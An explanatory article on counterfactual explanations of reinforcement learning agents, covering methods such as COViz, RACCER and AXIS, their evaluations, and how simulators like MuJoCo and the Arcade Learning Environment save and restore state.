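# How counterfactual explanations of agents depend on accurate simulators and on starting from arbitrary states

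## What a simulated counterfactual explanation is

A simulated counterfactual explanation explains an agent's decision by simulating what would have happened otherwise. An agent is a program that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as the controller of a driverless car. An analyst resets a simulation of the environment to the moment of the decision, changes the action or the circumstances, runs the simulation forward, and compares the outcomes. The technique belongs to explainable reinforcement learning, the study of why agents trained by trial and error act as they do. Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers from that field in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and noted that counterfactual methods are still rare.

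### A lane change as a decision process

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) opens with a driving example. Another vehicle cuts in front of a driverless car and begins to slow down. The driverless car changes lanes, and a passenger asks why. The paper's system, CEMA, answers that the change shortens the time to the destination. When the passenger asks why it was faster, CEMA replies that the other vehicle is slower and decelerating. Both answers depend on journeys that never took place, in which the driverless car stayed in its lane or the other driver behaved differently.

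The usual mathematical description of such a situation is the Markov decision process. It has four parts, and a policy then acts within it:

- A state s holds everything about the road at one instant that bears on what comes next, such as the position, speed and lane of each vehicle.
- An action a is something the car can do in that state, such as keeping its lane or moving left.
- The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each possible next state s′ after action a in state s. The other driver's reactions are part of these probabilities, because from the car's point of view the other driver belongs to the environment.
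- The reward R(s, a) is a number that scores each step, for instance with a small penalty for every second on the road and a very large one for a collision.
- The policy π is the rule by which the car chooses an action from what it observes.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything that affects what happens next. Real cars observe only part of the state (a lorry may hide a cyclist), so researchers call the process partially observable. The policy chooses actions from the observation, but what happens next on the road still depends on the full state, including the hidden cyclist.

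Running the policy produces an alternating sequence of states and actions. The sequence that occurred is the factual trajectory. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, usually with later rewards discounted, and the action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy π from then on. Suppose the reward is −1 per second, without discounting. If the car would need 52 seconds on average to reach its destination after keeping its lane, and 43 after changing, then Q^π(s, keep) = −52 and Q^π(s, change) = −43. The answer "to get there sooner" refers to this nine-second difference. A log of the journey contains only one travel time, for the action the car took, so the travel time for the other action has to come from another source.

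### Three counterfactual questions

"Why did you change lanes?" can turn into at least three different counterfactual questions, and they do not all call for a simulation.

To find out what would have happened if an agent had acted otherwise, the analyst keeps the situation as it was and forces another action. The answer is a claim about consequences, so it always needs an account of what would follow from that action. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) let language models put such queries to a driving simulator. In one scenario, a user asked why a car had moved left. DeepSeek-V3 wrote that in the run where the car stayed in its lane, it had to slow down significantly because a neighbouring vehicle merged into its path.

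"Acted otherwise" also needs a duration. That simulator runs at 20 steps per second, and forcing the car to keep its lane for one step would change almost nothing, since the policy could begin the same manoeuvre at the next step. Gyevnár and colleagues therefore force whole manoeuvres, such as a lane change, each of which runs until a stopping condition holds. An explanation that compares keeping the lane with changing it must specify how long the car has to keep its lane and what policy takes over afterwards.

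To ask what would have happened in a different situation, the analyst changes the world and leaves the agent's policy alone. The other vehicle might be absent, or further ahead, or might not have merged. According to DeepSeek-V3's output for the same scenario, the car made smooth progress without changing lanes when the other vehicle did not merge. Not all such questions need a simulation. To find out what the policy would have chosen at that instant with the other car ten metres further on, the analyst can edit the observation and run the policy once. To find out whether the car would have changed lanes at all, or when it would have arrived, the analyst has to simulate the traffic from that point on. A simulation is also necessary when the change happens earlier. If a vehicle had never been on the road, the driverless car would have approached the moment in question differently, and perhaps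 at a different speed.

A counterfactual explanation can start from a different choice and work back to the circumstances that would have led the agent to make it. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) gives the standard definition. For an agent that takes action a in state s, a counterfactual state s′ is a minimally changed version of s in which the policy picks a′ instead. In one of the paper's examples, the agent moves right in a frame of the game Space Invaders but shoots in a slightly altered version of that frame. Finding s′ requires searching over inputs and evaluating the policy many times, but it doesn't require predicting what happens in the game afterwards.

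Doing without an environment model has limits. *RACCER* (2023) points out that two states can look alike and still be many actions apart, so a small edit to the picture may describe a situation that the agent could hardly have reached. It also gives an example of a misleading counterfactual, in which an explanation might claim that the agent would have gone to the door had it picked up the red key first, although the policy prefers the blue key and would seldom hold the red one. Ruling out such answers requires knowing which states follow from which actions and how likely the policy is to take those actions. Answering the third question to that standard therefore requires an environment model too.

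Explaining a choice larger than a single action can also require simulation. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue that an agent's behaviour depends not only on the features of its current state but also on its goal, its preference among objectives, unexpected events and social expectations. They allow the thing explained to be an action, a plan or an entire policy. To adapt their example, a passenger in a driverless taxi wants to know why it took a longer route, not why it made one small turn of the wheel. The route depends on both the policy and the road, so unless the agent computes and stores its plan explicitly, finding out which route it would have taken requires simulating the drive.

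The terminology can be confusing. Saulières reserves "counterfactual explanation" for the third question, which part of the input must change for the output to change. Gajcin and Dusparic classify comparisons between the outcomes of two actions as "contrastive explanations". In the wider sense, all three questions are counterfactual because each concerns something that did not happen. Simulation matters most for the first two.

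### Why classifiers do not raise the problem

The third question came to reinforcement learning from research on classifiers, programs that map an input to a label or score and then stop. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the program returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned score p′ if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. For example, a bank's program refuses a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £35,000. One can check this claim by running the program again with the higher income.

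That check doesn't depend on how the world works. The 2017 paper states that such statements describe the program's "beliefs", which need not match reality, and that making them requires no knowledge of causal relationships. The practical difficulty is the number of queries. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) treats the task as locating the classifier's decision boundary with as few evaluations as possible, because evaluations can be resource-intensive and access to the program limited. The same check works for a single decision by an agent's policy. But the agent's action changes the next input it receives, and that input isn't available to type in.

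Explanations of classifiers run into a related difficulty when they are used as advice. Telling the applicant to earn £5,000 more assumes that she can do so without changing anything else the program uses, such as her time in her present job. Gajcin and Dusparic report that without the full causal model, no method can guarantee that a recommended course of action will bring about the desired decision. The classifier's exemption therefore covers statements about the classifier but not statements about what will happen to the applicant.

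### The two requirements

To answer a question about consequences, the analyst needs an environment model that correctly predicts what follows an action. The analyst also needs a way to start that model at the branch point, the state where the counterfactual trajectory leaves the factual one. Gyevnár and colleagues similarly require their driving simulator to let them override the agents' policies to force certain actions, and then run the environment forward from a given joint state of all the vehicles.

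Accuracy and the ability to start from any state can fail separately. A traffic simulator with excellent physics and realistic drivers is little help with the passenger's question if every run must begin in the depot, because the situation at issue may not come up again. A crude simulator may load the exact positions and speeds from the moment of the lane change but then make the other driver brake in a way no real driver would, producing a wrong answer that looks the same as a correct one.

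Correct prediction is also a strict demand, because the simulator must predict how the environment responds to an intervention. A model that has learned from ordinary traffic which scenes usually follow which may still be wrong about what happens when the car does something unusual. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) makes this point about video generators, which can produce very realistic futures but are unreliable as simulators if they lose track of hidden state or of what an action causes.

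Starting at the branch point is also difficult because the state includes things that nobody recorded. Gyevnar and colleagues assume in their 2023 experiments that the driverless car can observe the local state in full, but even then it cannot observe the other drivers' goals. A simulation that places every vehicle correctly but gives the slowing car the wrong exit as its goal starts from a different state. The random events of the original journey raise a similar problem, because asking what would have happened on that particular occasion, with the same luck, is narrower than asking what tends to happen when a car keeps its lane in such a state. The narrower question calls for a structural causal model.

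### Levels of access to an environment

How much of this an analyst can do depends on what access the environment allows. Reinforcement learning researchers have classified environments by access because an agent learns faster if it can jump back to an instructive state. Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*, distinguish online access, where every run begins at a normal start, from local access, where runs can also restart from states already observed, and random access, where any state and action can be queried. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also covers the offline case, where a sample is a tuple of state, action, next state and reward. Adding replay, which matters more for explaining than for learning, makes five levels. The table shows the most an analyst can establish about the lane change at each level,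 assuming the analyst can also run the policy.

| Level of access | What the analyst can do | What it can settle about the lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded logs only | Read past journeys and run the policy on edited observations | Which small difference would have changed the immediate choice |
| Reset to a normal start | Run new journeys under any policy | What usually follows when a car keeps its lane in traffic of this kind |
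| Replay of recorded actions | Repeat the logged actions from the same start, then depart from them | What would have followed from keeping the lane on that journey, if the replay stays on course |
| State restoration | Load the saved moment as often as needed | The same, without relying on replay, and what would have followed had the other driver acted differently from then on |
| Arbitrary state initialisation | Begin in any state, visited or not | What would have followed with the other car absent, further off or faster |

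People misread an agent's logs most easily when the agent performs well. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) compared two agents in a small maze with a reward at the end of either the left or the right arm. In the ordinary mazes, the type of floor always matched the side of the reward, and both agents went left with probability 0.996 when the reward was on the left. The experimenters then moved the reward independently of the floor. When the reward was on the left, the second agent still went left with probability 0.996, but the first did so with probability 0.536 because it had been following the floor. No number of logs from the ordinary mazes could have distinguished the two agents, because the floor and the reward never disagreed in them.

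Resetting to a normal start provides new evidence, but about averages. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) defines online access as the ability to submit any policy and receive a trajectory that begins from the usual distribution of starting states. An analyst could submit a copy of the car's policy that never changes lanes behind a slowing vehicle, and compare arrival times over thousands of journeys. The comparison would show the passenger whether changing lanes in that situation generally saves time, but not whether it saved time on this journey.

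Replay can return to a particular occasion without saved states, provided that the same actions lead to the same state. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) uses a version of replay on a software agent that searches for documents over several steps. The experiment reuses the logged steps before a chosen step, deletes one of the ten documents shown at that step, and lets the agent continue. Repeating this for each document at each step shows which documents the later search depended on. The paper attributes any later difference to the missing document alone, which is right only if the agent's random choices do not vary between runs. Exact replay is harder in traffic, because a single driver who reacts differently in the second run can change the situation before the replay reaches the lane change.

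State restoration removes that dependence on how the simulator gets back to an earlier state. Yin and colleagues consider it easy to provide in most simulators, for example by saving a checkpoint of the simulator's state. It answers the first counterfactual question directly. It also answers part of the second, because the analyst can restore the moment before the other vehicle merged and force that vehicle to stay in its lane, but it cannot produce a moment that never occurred.

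That requires arbitrary state initialisation, which theorists call a generative model. It can replace state restoration, because the states it accepts include those already visited. However, each query returns only one step, so a run of H steps takes H queries, as *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* notes. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also describe a weaker arrangement in which runs may begin from a prepared distribution of exploratory states. This provides varied starting points, but the analyst cannot choose the particular state the passenger is asking about. Arbitrary initialisation is rare outside theory. Yin and colleagues observe that it is often difficult or impossible to support in large environments, because nobody can list in advance which positions and velocities of a robot arm are physically valid, or which images could be real frames of a video game.

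## How the methods branch a simulation to explain a decision

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduced COViz, one of the simplest methods for branching a simulation. At every step of a run, COViz briefly tries one other action, then returns to the state it branched from. Other methods differ in what they force the agent to do, how long the alternative runs, and how they pick the alternatives.

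### Forcing one action and returning

Amitai and colleagues tested COViz on a simulated multi-lane motorway. The agent drives one car among others, and at each step it can speed up, slow down, move left, move right or do nothing. The algorithm goes through a drive as follows:

1. Start the simulation and read the initial state s.
2. Obtain two actions for s, the one the policy prefers and an alternative. By default the alternative is the action that the policy ranks second.
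3. Advance the simulation with the alternative action. From the next state on, let the policy choose again, until the branch contains k new states.
4. Store the branch and reload the simulation at s.
5. Advance the simulation with the preferred action, add the new state to the record of the drive, and return to step 2 unless the drive has ended.

At the end, the algorithm pairs each branch with what the car actually did from the same state. The user watches both in one video, where a red rectangle marks the car on the alternative course as it separates from the real car. The experiments used k = 7, a value chosen for the motorway, so each branch consists of one forced action and six that the policy chose. Shorter branches end before a difference can appear, and in longer ones the later states increasingly influence the outcome.

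The alternative action is the policy's second-ranked one by default, but the analyst can change this. Amitai and colleagues assume that the second-ranked action is the most likely alternative and often the most informative one for non-experts. But a passenger who asks why the car didn't brake won't get an answer from this default if the policy ranked braking third.

The method depends on step 4. Without it, step 5 would continue from the end of the imaginary drive, and the record would no longer show what the agent did. In the pseudo-code, step 4 is a single call, reloadSimulation(s), described in the text only as returning the agent to s. The call has no other argument, so s must contain everything the simulator needs to continue, including whatever determines the other vehicles' next moves. The agent's input, an array of 25 numbers, is unlikely to be enough. COViz therefore assumes that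 the simulator can restore its own state.

The number of extra simulation steps is the length of the drive multiplied by k. A drive of 80 steps, the maximum in training, needs 560 extra steps. Amitai and colleagues ran 200 drives for each agent in advance, so the user does not have to wait.

At every state along a recorded run, *Know your Trajectory* (Clifford F, Jay and colleagues, 2025) forces an action different from the original, then lets the policy choose the actions that follow. It compares the total reward and length of the resulting trajectories with those of the original. The paper cites Frost and others (2022) for an earlier use of rollouts to answer what-if questions. It tests the method in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a jointed pendulum up to a target height, and LunarLander, where it has to land a spacecraft.

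Running every branch to its end avoids having to choose k but takes more computation. A 319-step landing would require roughly 51,000 simulated steps if the branches finish at about the same time as the original, compared with about 2,200 for seven-step branches. *Know your Trajectory* does not explain how the simulation returns to each state, or which action the procedure forces when several alternatives are available.

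### Choosing which branches to show

A single drive can produce 80 pairs of trajectories, far more than anyone will watch, so COViz ranks the states and shows only a few. In the user studies it showed four per agent. The score for a state s_i is

Im(s_i) = | V(s^p_{i+k}) − V(s^q_{i+k}) |

where V is the agent's own estimate of how much reward it can still expect from a state, s^p_{i+k} is the state the car actually reached k steps later, and s^q_{i+k} is the state at the end of the counterfactual branch. A high score means that the forced action left the agent in a much better or worse position by its own estimate. Because the estimate comes from the agent, the ranking can pass over a state in which the agent wrongly values two very different outcomes the same. It also ignores any reward that the car collects during the k steps.

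Amitai and colleagues first tried a more obvious criterion, the gap between the action values Q of the agent's options at the branch point. In the states with the largest gaps, the agent had a strong incentive to return to its original course immediately after the forced action, so the two drives looked almost identical. They note that this depends on the environment, since some mistakes cannot be undone. They also acknowledge that constraining only one action is a general weakness of COViz. Where control is continuous, one deviation is often negligible or easy to reverse, so they suggest forcing a sequence of actions, much as Gyevnár and colleagues force whole manoeuvres.

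Clifford F and colleagues rank whole trajectories. For each state, they take the difference between the highest and lowest action values, a common measure of how much the choice of action matters, and multiply it by a second factor. In V-Goal, the version that worked best, this factor uses the agent's value estimate to measure how close the state is to the goal. A trajectory's score is the average of these products over its steps. They scored runs collected throughout training, which included good and bad ones. In LunarLander, the five runs that V-Goal ranked highest had an average reward of 207, against 117 for the five that the common measure ranked highest. In Acrobot the difference was small, with average lengths of 68.8 and 70.0 steps.

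They then branched the best run from each ranking. Every alternative to the run that V-Goal selected was worse, taking longer in Acrobot and earning less reward in LunarLander. Some alternatives to the run that the older ranking selected were better than the run itself. They consider this a failure of the older ranking, which they say provides a "confusing or incorrect explanation".

That conclusion is doubtful. If a forced alternative beats what the agent did, the agent may have made a mistake, and a user deciding whether to trust it should know. A procedure that explains only runs that no single deviation improves will always make the agent look good. The comparison may also be confounded, because the runs came from different stages of training and the paper does not specify whether the policy that takes over after the forced action is the one that produced the run. If a later, better policy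 takes over, an alternative could do better for that reason alone.

The ranking is less useful for a fully trained agent, because its runs are nearly all of the same quality. For such agents, Clifford F and colleagues propose branching only at the few states where the agent's choice matters most.

### Searching for a state in which the agent chooses differently

*RACCER* uses branching to find circumstances in which an agent would have made another choice. Given the current state x and a target action a′, it searches for a sequence of actions A that leads from x to a state x′ in which the policy picks a′. The resulting explanation describes how the agent could come to choose a′ from x, but not what would have happened had the past been different.

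Three measures determine how good a candidate is. All of them are penalties, so lower is better:

- Reachability is the number of actions in the sequence, R(x, A) = len(A).
- Fidelity is F(x, A) = 1 − ∏ p(a), where the product runs over the actions in A and p(a) is the probability of the agent choosing each one. The formula derives these probabilities from the agent's action values.
- Stochastic certainty is S(x, A, a′) = 1 − P[M(x′) = a′ | x′ = A(x)], where M is the policy and A(x) is the state that the sequence leads to. It is the chance that the policy does *not* pick the target action on arrival.

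The search minimises L = αR + βF + γS, with the sequence length scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For example, if a sequence has two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 and ends with the target action in nine runs out of ten, its fidelity F is 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6 and its certainty S is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Dividing its length by the maximum of 20 gives a reachability R of 0.1, so L is 0.8 when each weight is 1.

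All three measures require running the environment. The length of the sequence depends on where each action leads, and fidelity depends on the agent's action values in the states along the way. Measuring certainty takes repeated runs, because chance events can intervene before the agent arrives. In one of the paper's two test environments, the agent has to shoot a dragon in a game on a 5 × 5 grid. Trees and walls grow back at random and block its line of fire, so a sequence of actions that clears the line in one run may fail in another.

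The algorithm builds a tree with x at its root. In each iteration it selects a node that is either promising or little explored, tries every available action from there, and adds the resulting states as new nodes. It samples the results of an action when they are random. It then scores the new nodes and uses the scores to update the nodes above them. After 300 iterations it discards the nodes in which the policy would not choose a′, and returns the remaining node with the lowest L.

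To estimate certainty, the algorithm replays the sequence from x ten times and counts how often the policy then chooses a′. In a game with six actions, 300 iterations would add 1,800 nodes if each action were sampled once, and scoring them would take 18,000 replays for a single explanation. Every expansion starts from a state in the tree and every replay starts from x, so the simulator has to restore states repeatedly. The paper describes this requirement only as access to the environment. It also claims that the method works for any reinforcement learning agent, although the fidelity formula requires action values, which some agents never compute.

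The experiments compare *RACCER* with GANterfactual-RL, which uses a neural network to redraw a state as one where the agent would act differently, without any model of the environment. In the grid game, the policy chose the target action in 58% of the redrawn states. It did so in 100% of the states RACCER returned, because RACCER's search discards all others. However, RACCER returned a counterfactual in only 75.4% of cases, although in 80 of the 123 failures a well-trained agent would never have taken the target action.

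RACCER also scored far better on its own three measures, partly because a redrawn state that did not appear in a search tree received the worst possible score of 1. Fidelity was poor even for RACCER, at 0.79 in the grid game, which means that the sequences it found had an average probability of about 0.21. Such explanations mostly show users routes that the agent would probably not take. In Frozen Lake, the other test environment, the share of cases in which the search found a result fell from 80.75% to 43.5% when the agent had received a tenth of the usual training.

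### Letting a language model choose the interventions

COViz applies the same intervention everywhere, and RACCER tries all the actions it can. AXIS, the system behind the driving explanations that DeepSeek-V3 wrote, leaves the choice of intervention to a language model. Gyevnár and colleagues give the model a text description of what the driverless car observed, the user's question, and four kinds of query for the simulator:

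- `add` puts a new vehicle at a chosen starting point, with a chosen destination.
- `remove` takes a vehicle out from the start of the simulation.
- `whatif` forces a vehicle to carry out a manoeuvre from a chosen time.
- `what` looks up the state and action of a vehicle at a chosen time.

In each round, the language model writes one query and the simulator runs it. A program turns the resulting positions, manoeuvres and rewards into text, and the model drafts an explanation from that text. This repeats until the model outputs "DONE", which happened after about five rounds on average, or until it reaches the limit of ten rounds. The model then writes a final explanation from everything it has collected.

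The 2026 version of the paper illustrates this with the lane change. The query `remove(1)` deletes the vehicle that cut in. In the new run the driverless car stays in its lane, so the model attributes the lane change to that vehicle. The query `whatif(0, [follow-lane], 40)` makes the driverless car keep its lane from time step 40, and safety and efficiency are worse. A `what` query shows that a third vehicle was giving way at the time, and the model rules it out as a cause.

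Gyevnár and colleagues base this procedure on the counterfactual effect size model. According to this psychological theory, people tend to pick as the cause a factor that correlates with the event across many similar situations they imagine. If a drunk driver hits a tree, people are more likely to blame the alcohol than the tree, because in the similar situations they imagine, the driver crashes when drunk but not when sober.

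The two versions of the paper describe the requirements differently. Gyevnár and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was enough to be able to override policies and start from a given joint state, so most current training environments for multiple agents would work. The 2026 version mainly assumes a simulator that approximates both the transition probabilities and the policies of all the agents. On a road, this means a model of how every other driver decides. The experiments meet this condition easily because all the vehicles follow planning algorithms that are part of the simulator, whereas the decision rules of human drivers are not directly available.

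The four queries also differ in what they require of the simulator. A `what` query about the recorded journey needs only a lookup, while `whatif` needs the joint state at the chosen time. The `remove` query deletes the vehicle from the beginning, so the simulator has to run the whole journey again without it. The `add` query requires the most, because it puts a vehicle where there was none, which takes a limited form of arbitrary state initialisation.

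AXIS's memory also contains only one car's observations, while a rollout starts from the joint state of all the vehicles. In three of the ten test scenarios, a vehicle is out of sight. The program that generated a simulated journey can presumably supply the missing values, but a log from a real road could not.

### What the evaluations measured

The user studies of COViz tested whether people could work out an agent's preferences. Amitai and colleagues trained three agents with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants watched four scenarios for each agent and judged which of two rewards mattered more to it. Some participants saw reward decomposition, which doesn't require simulating alternatives and uses a bar chart to show how much reward of each kind the agent expects from an action.

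In the first study, with 115 participants after exclusions, each person saw one type of explanation. The average share of correct answers was 0.42 with COViz, 0.45 with reward decomposition and 0.64 with both together. A control group that saw only clips of the agent driving scored 0.31. In the second study, all 49 participants saw every type of explanation, and the scores were 0.40, 0.48 and 0.63, in the same order. In both studies, the combination was significantly better than either method alone, but COViz and reward decomposition did not differ significantly from each other.

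So the simulated branches added something that the bar chart lacked, but on their own they did no better than the chart. It's also unclear how much either method alone improved on guessing. The paper reports that both did, but a choice between two rewards suggests a chance level of 0.5, and all four of those scores are below that. The combination helped participants most, but in the second study 26 of the 49 ranked it last, and 28 ranked COViz first.

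None of this tests whether participants understood the consequences of the agent's actions. They had to infer the agent's goal, and nobody asked them what would have happened if the agent had braked.

The study in *RACCER* tested prediction more directly. It showed 63 people counterfactual states from RACCER and another 58 people states from GANterfactual-RL. For each of two agents, participants studied ten decisions with their counterfactuals, then predicted the agent's action in ten further states without help. The RACCER group predicted correctly 76.19% of the time and the GANterfactual-RL group 70.94%, a modest but statistically significant difference. Participants also had to choose between the two agents, one of which kept costs low while the other finished quickly. The RACCER group chose correctly 53.17% of the time and the GANterfactual-RL group 58.62%. This difference was not significant,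 and neither figure is far from the 50% expected from guessing. Participants rated RACCER's explanations as more useful, detailed and complete, but not significantly more trustworthy.

In the evaluation of AXIS, a language model, Claude 3.5, graded the explanations, and no people took part. Gyevnár and colleagues used 22 user questions about ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. Five of the scenarios showed ordinary traffic, two included a driver who behaved irrationally, and three contained a hidden vehicle. Claude scored each explanation for correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with one the researchers had written. It also used the explanation to pick the car's goal and its next action from four options each. The table compares explanations that each model wrote from the recorded observations alone with those it wrote using AXIS.

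| Model | Correctness (1–5), without → with AXIS | Goal prediction, without → with AXIS | Action prediction, without → with AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.50 |

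The name in the fourth row is uncertain because the 2025 version lists OpenAI's o1 among its models in the text but gives results for o4-mini. The 2026 version's abstract repeats the headline gains of at least 7.7% in correctness for all five models and of 23% in goal prediction for four of them.

Those percentages are relative and come from small numbers. GPT-4.1's improvement in goal prediction from 0.59 to 0.73 means it answered three more of the 22 questions correctly. Action prediction improved for two models and got worse for three. Without an explanation, Claude picked the right goal 56% of the time and the right action 53% of the time, so some of the explanations made its predictions worse.

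Some of the gain in correctness may also come from taking the best of several drafts. Gyevnár and colleagues report AXIS's explanation from its best round, which they selected using Claude's own scores for correctness and preference, while the comparison explanations were written in one attempt. Claude's preference scores, which separately measure qualities such as completeness and trustworthiness, fell for three of the five models. According to Gyevnár and colleagues, Claude often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which human readers might not miss. They plan a study with people.

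The intermediate drafts also show that a good simulator does not guarantee a good explanation. Around the seventh round, Llama 3.3 70B tended to query the simulator about an unrelated change, usually removing a vehicle it had not yet tested, and then based its whole explanation on that result. Scores dropped but mostly recovered in the next round.

### What each method demands of the environment

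In the experiments on all four methods, the agent acted in a simulated environment, and the counterfactuals came from the same kind of simulation. Because there was no separate real world for the simulator to model inaccurately, the results provide little evidence about how reliable the explanations would be with an inaccurate environment model. The table lists what each method needs to start and run its branches.

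| Method | What it changes | Where a branch starts | What the environment must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| COViz | One action, after which the policy resumes for the rest of k steps | Every state of a simulated drive | Restoring each state once, after a short rollout |
| Clifford F and colleagues | One action, after which the policy resumes until the run ends | Every state of a recorded run | Returning to each recorded state and running to the end |
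| *RACCER* | A sequence of up to 20 actions | The state to be explained and the states in the search tree | Restoring states many times, with chance events free to vary between replays |
| AXIS, `whatif` | A whole manoeuvre by any vehicle | A chosen time in the journey | Restoring the joint state, overriding one policy and simulating the other drivers |
| AXIS, `remove` | The presence of a vehicle | The start of the journey | Rerunning the journey without that vehicle |
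| AXIS, `add` | The presence, position and destination of a new vehicle | A state with the new vehicle in it | Placing a vehicle in a position that none occupied |

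## Returning a simulator to an earlier state

COViz returns to a branch point with a call that must restore everything that affects what happens next. The other methods need something equivalent.

### What a complete saved state contains

A saved state is complete if the same actions and the same chance events always lead from it to the same continuation. In a simulated bike-sharing scheme, for example, an agent moves bikes between docking stations so that customers can find one. A complete state of such a simulation, or of a simulated robot or road, can have six parts:

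- Visible variables appear in the agent's observation, such as the number of bikes at each station, the weather and the time of day.
- Hidden variables affect the future but do not appear in the observation. The number of broken docks at a station may be one.
- Pending events are things the simulator has already scheduled. If a customer set off at 07:50 and will arrive at 08:10, the simulator holds that arrival in a queue.
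- The random-number generator is a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence of numbers, from which the simulator takes its chance events. The saved state has to record how far along the sequence the run has got.
- The physics solver, which works out the forces between touching objects, keeps values from one step to use in the next.
- The explained policy and any other agents may have memories. A policy that looks at the last four observations needs the previous three as well as the current one, and a simulated driver may be halfway through a manoeuvre.

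How much has to be saved depends on how the simulator works. *SmartFlow Reinforcement Learning and Agentic AI for Bike-Sharing Optimisation* (2026) describes a simulator that advances an hour at a time and adjusts the stock at every station using historical demand. Its state would consist almost entirely of the station stocks and the simulated time. A simulator that follows individual riders also has to save each rider's destination.

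### What existing save calls cover

Gymnasium, the standard Python interface between agents and environments, gives every environment a `step` call and a `reset` call but no call for saving its state. In *SmartFlow*, `reset` generates new random stocks for all the stations, which is useful for training but does not restore the stocks from a particular Tuesday morning. Developers of individual environments have to add their own save calls, which differ in what they save.

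The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games for testing agents, can save and restore a game's state. In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for shimmy.atari_env*, which connects the games to Gymnasium, `clone_state` leaves out the state of the random-number generator unless the caller asks for it. According to a comment in the code, restoring a state saved this way will "*not* give an identical environment".

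The omission matters because the games are random by default. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, in each frame the game ignores the agent's choice and repeats the previous action with probability 0.25. Suppose an analyst restores a state without the random number generator's state and repeats the recorded actions. Each time the agent switches to a new action, the original and restored runs treat the first frame alike with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The probability that they do so for ten switches in a row is less than 1%. Many one-frame delays are harmless, but some determine whether the bat reaches the ball. The rule also makes the previous action a hidden variable, since the screen may not show it.

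Even the fuller version of `clone_state` leaves out a second random number generator, outside the game emulator, which the wrapper uses when it is set to hold each action for a random number of frames. Copying the entire environment object in Python creates a new game at its start instead of preserving the current state, because the wrapper uses a Gymnasium helper that stores only the settings needed to create the environment.

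Returning a physics engine to an earlier state may also require restoring values stored for its solver. The *Simulation* page for MuJoCo, a widely used engine for simulating robots, distinguishes several kinds of state. The smallest, the physics state, consists of positions, velocities, the internal state of actuators such as artificial muscles, and a buffer of past signals for sensors and actuators with delays. The largest that one normally needs to save is the integration state, which adds the clock, the current controls and forces, and the accelerations from the previous step. The solver uses these accelerations as its first guess when it calculates contact forces.

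A different first guess barely affects a single step, because the solver normally converges to almost the same answer. But the answers can differ in their last digits, and in many physical systems such differences grow exponentially until the trajectories separate. To reproduce a run exactly from a state in the middle, MuJoCo therefore needs the stored accelerations. A run from the initial state doesn't need them, because the solver always starts it without a previous guess.

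*Restoring the MuJoCo State*, by ubi-coro, shows the usual procedure for a Gymnasium-style environment: save the integration state, take ten random steps, load the state again and recompute the quantities that depend on it. The integration state covers the physics but not variables kept by the surrounding program, such as a step counter, a target position or its own random generator, so the analyst has to save those separately. The same applies to masses or friction coefficients that the program changes at each reset, because MuJoCo stores them in its description of the robot, not in the state.

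Genesis World, another physics simulator, offers both a quick snapshot and a full checkpoint. According to its *Checkpoints and simulation state*, loading the snapshot has two side effects. The clock resets to zero, which would give the wrong time to a controller that relies on it, and later resets return to the snapshot. The table summarises what the calls restore.

| Call | What it restores | What it leaves out |
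|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium, `reset` with a seed | A normal start, repeatable if all randomness comes from the seeded generators | Everything that happened after the start |
| Arcade Learning Environment, `clone_state` by default | The state of the emulated game | The random-number generators |
| The same, with the generator included | The game and its generator | The wrapper's generator for random frame skipping |
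| MuJoCo, physics state | Positions, velocities, actuator states and delay buffers | The clock, current inputs and the solver's first guess |
| MuJoCo, integration state | Everything the next physics step uses from the run | Variables of the surrounding program |
| Genesis World, snapshot | Mainly positions and velocities | Contacts, constraint solution, solver caches and the clock |
| Genesis World, checkpoint | Everything one physics step passes to the next | The history of the sensors, which restart |

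None of these calls saves the memory of a policy that runs outside the simulator, so the analyst has to save that memory at the same moment as the simulator's state.

### Load, replay or steer

The most careful comparison of ways to return to a state comes from research on exploration rather than explanation. Go-Explore, an algorithm by Ecoffet and colleagues, is designed for games in which rewards are so rare that an agent acting at random almost never finds one. It keeps an archive of situations it has visited, returns to a promising one and explores from there. *Go-Explore* (2019) notes that returning is easiest if the simulator is deterministic and can be reset to its state at a previous visit. The algorithm can return by repeating the recorded actions, but saving and loading the emulator's state is more efficient.

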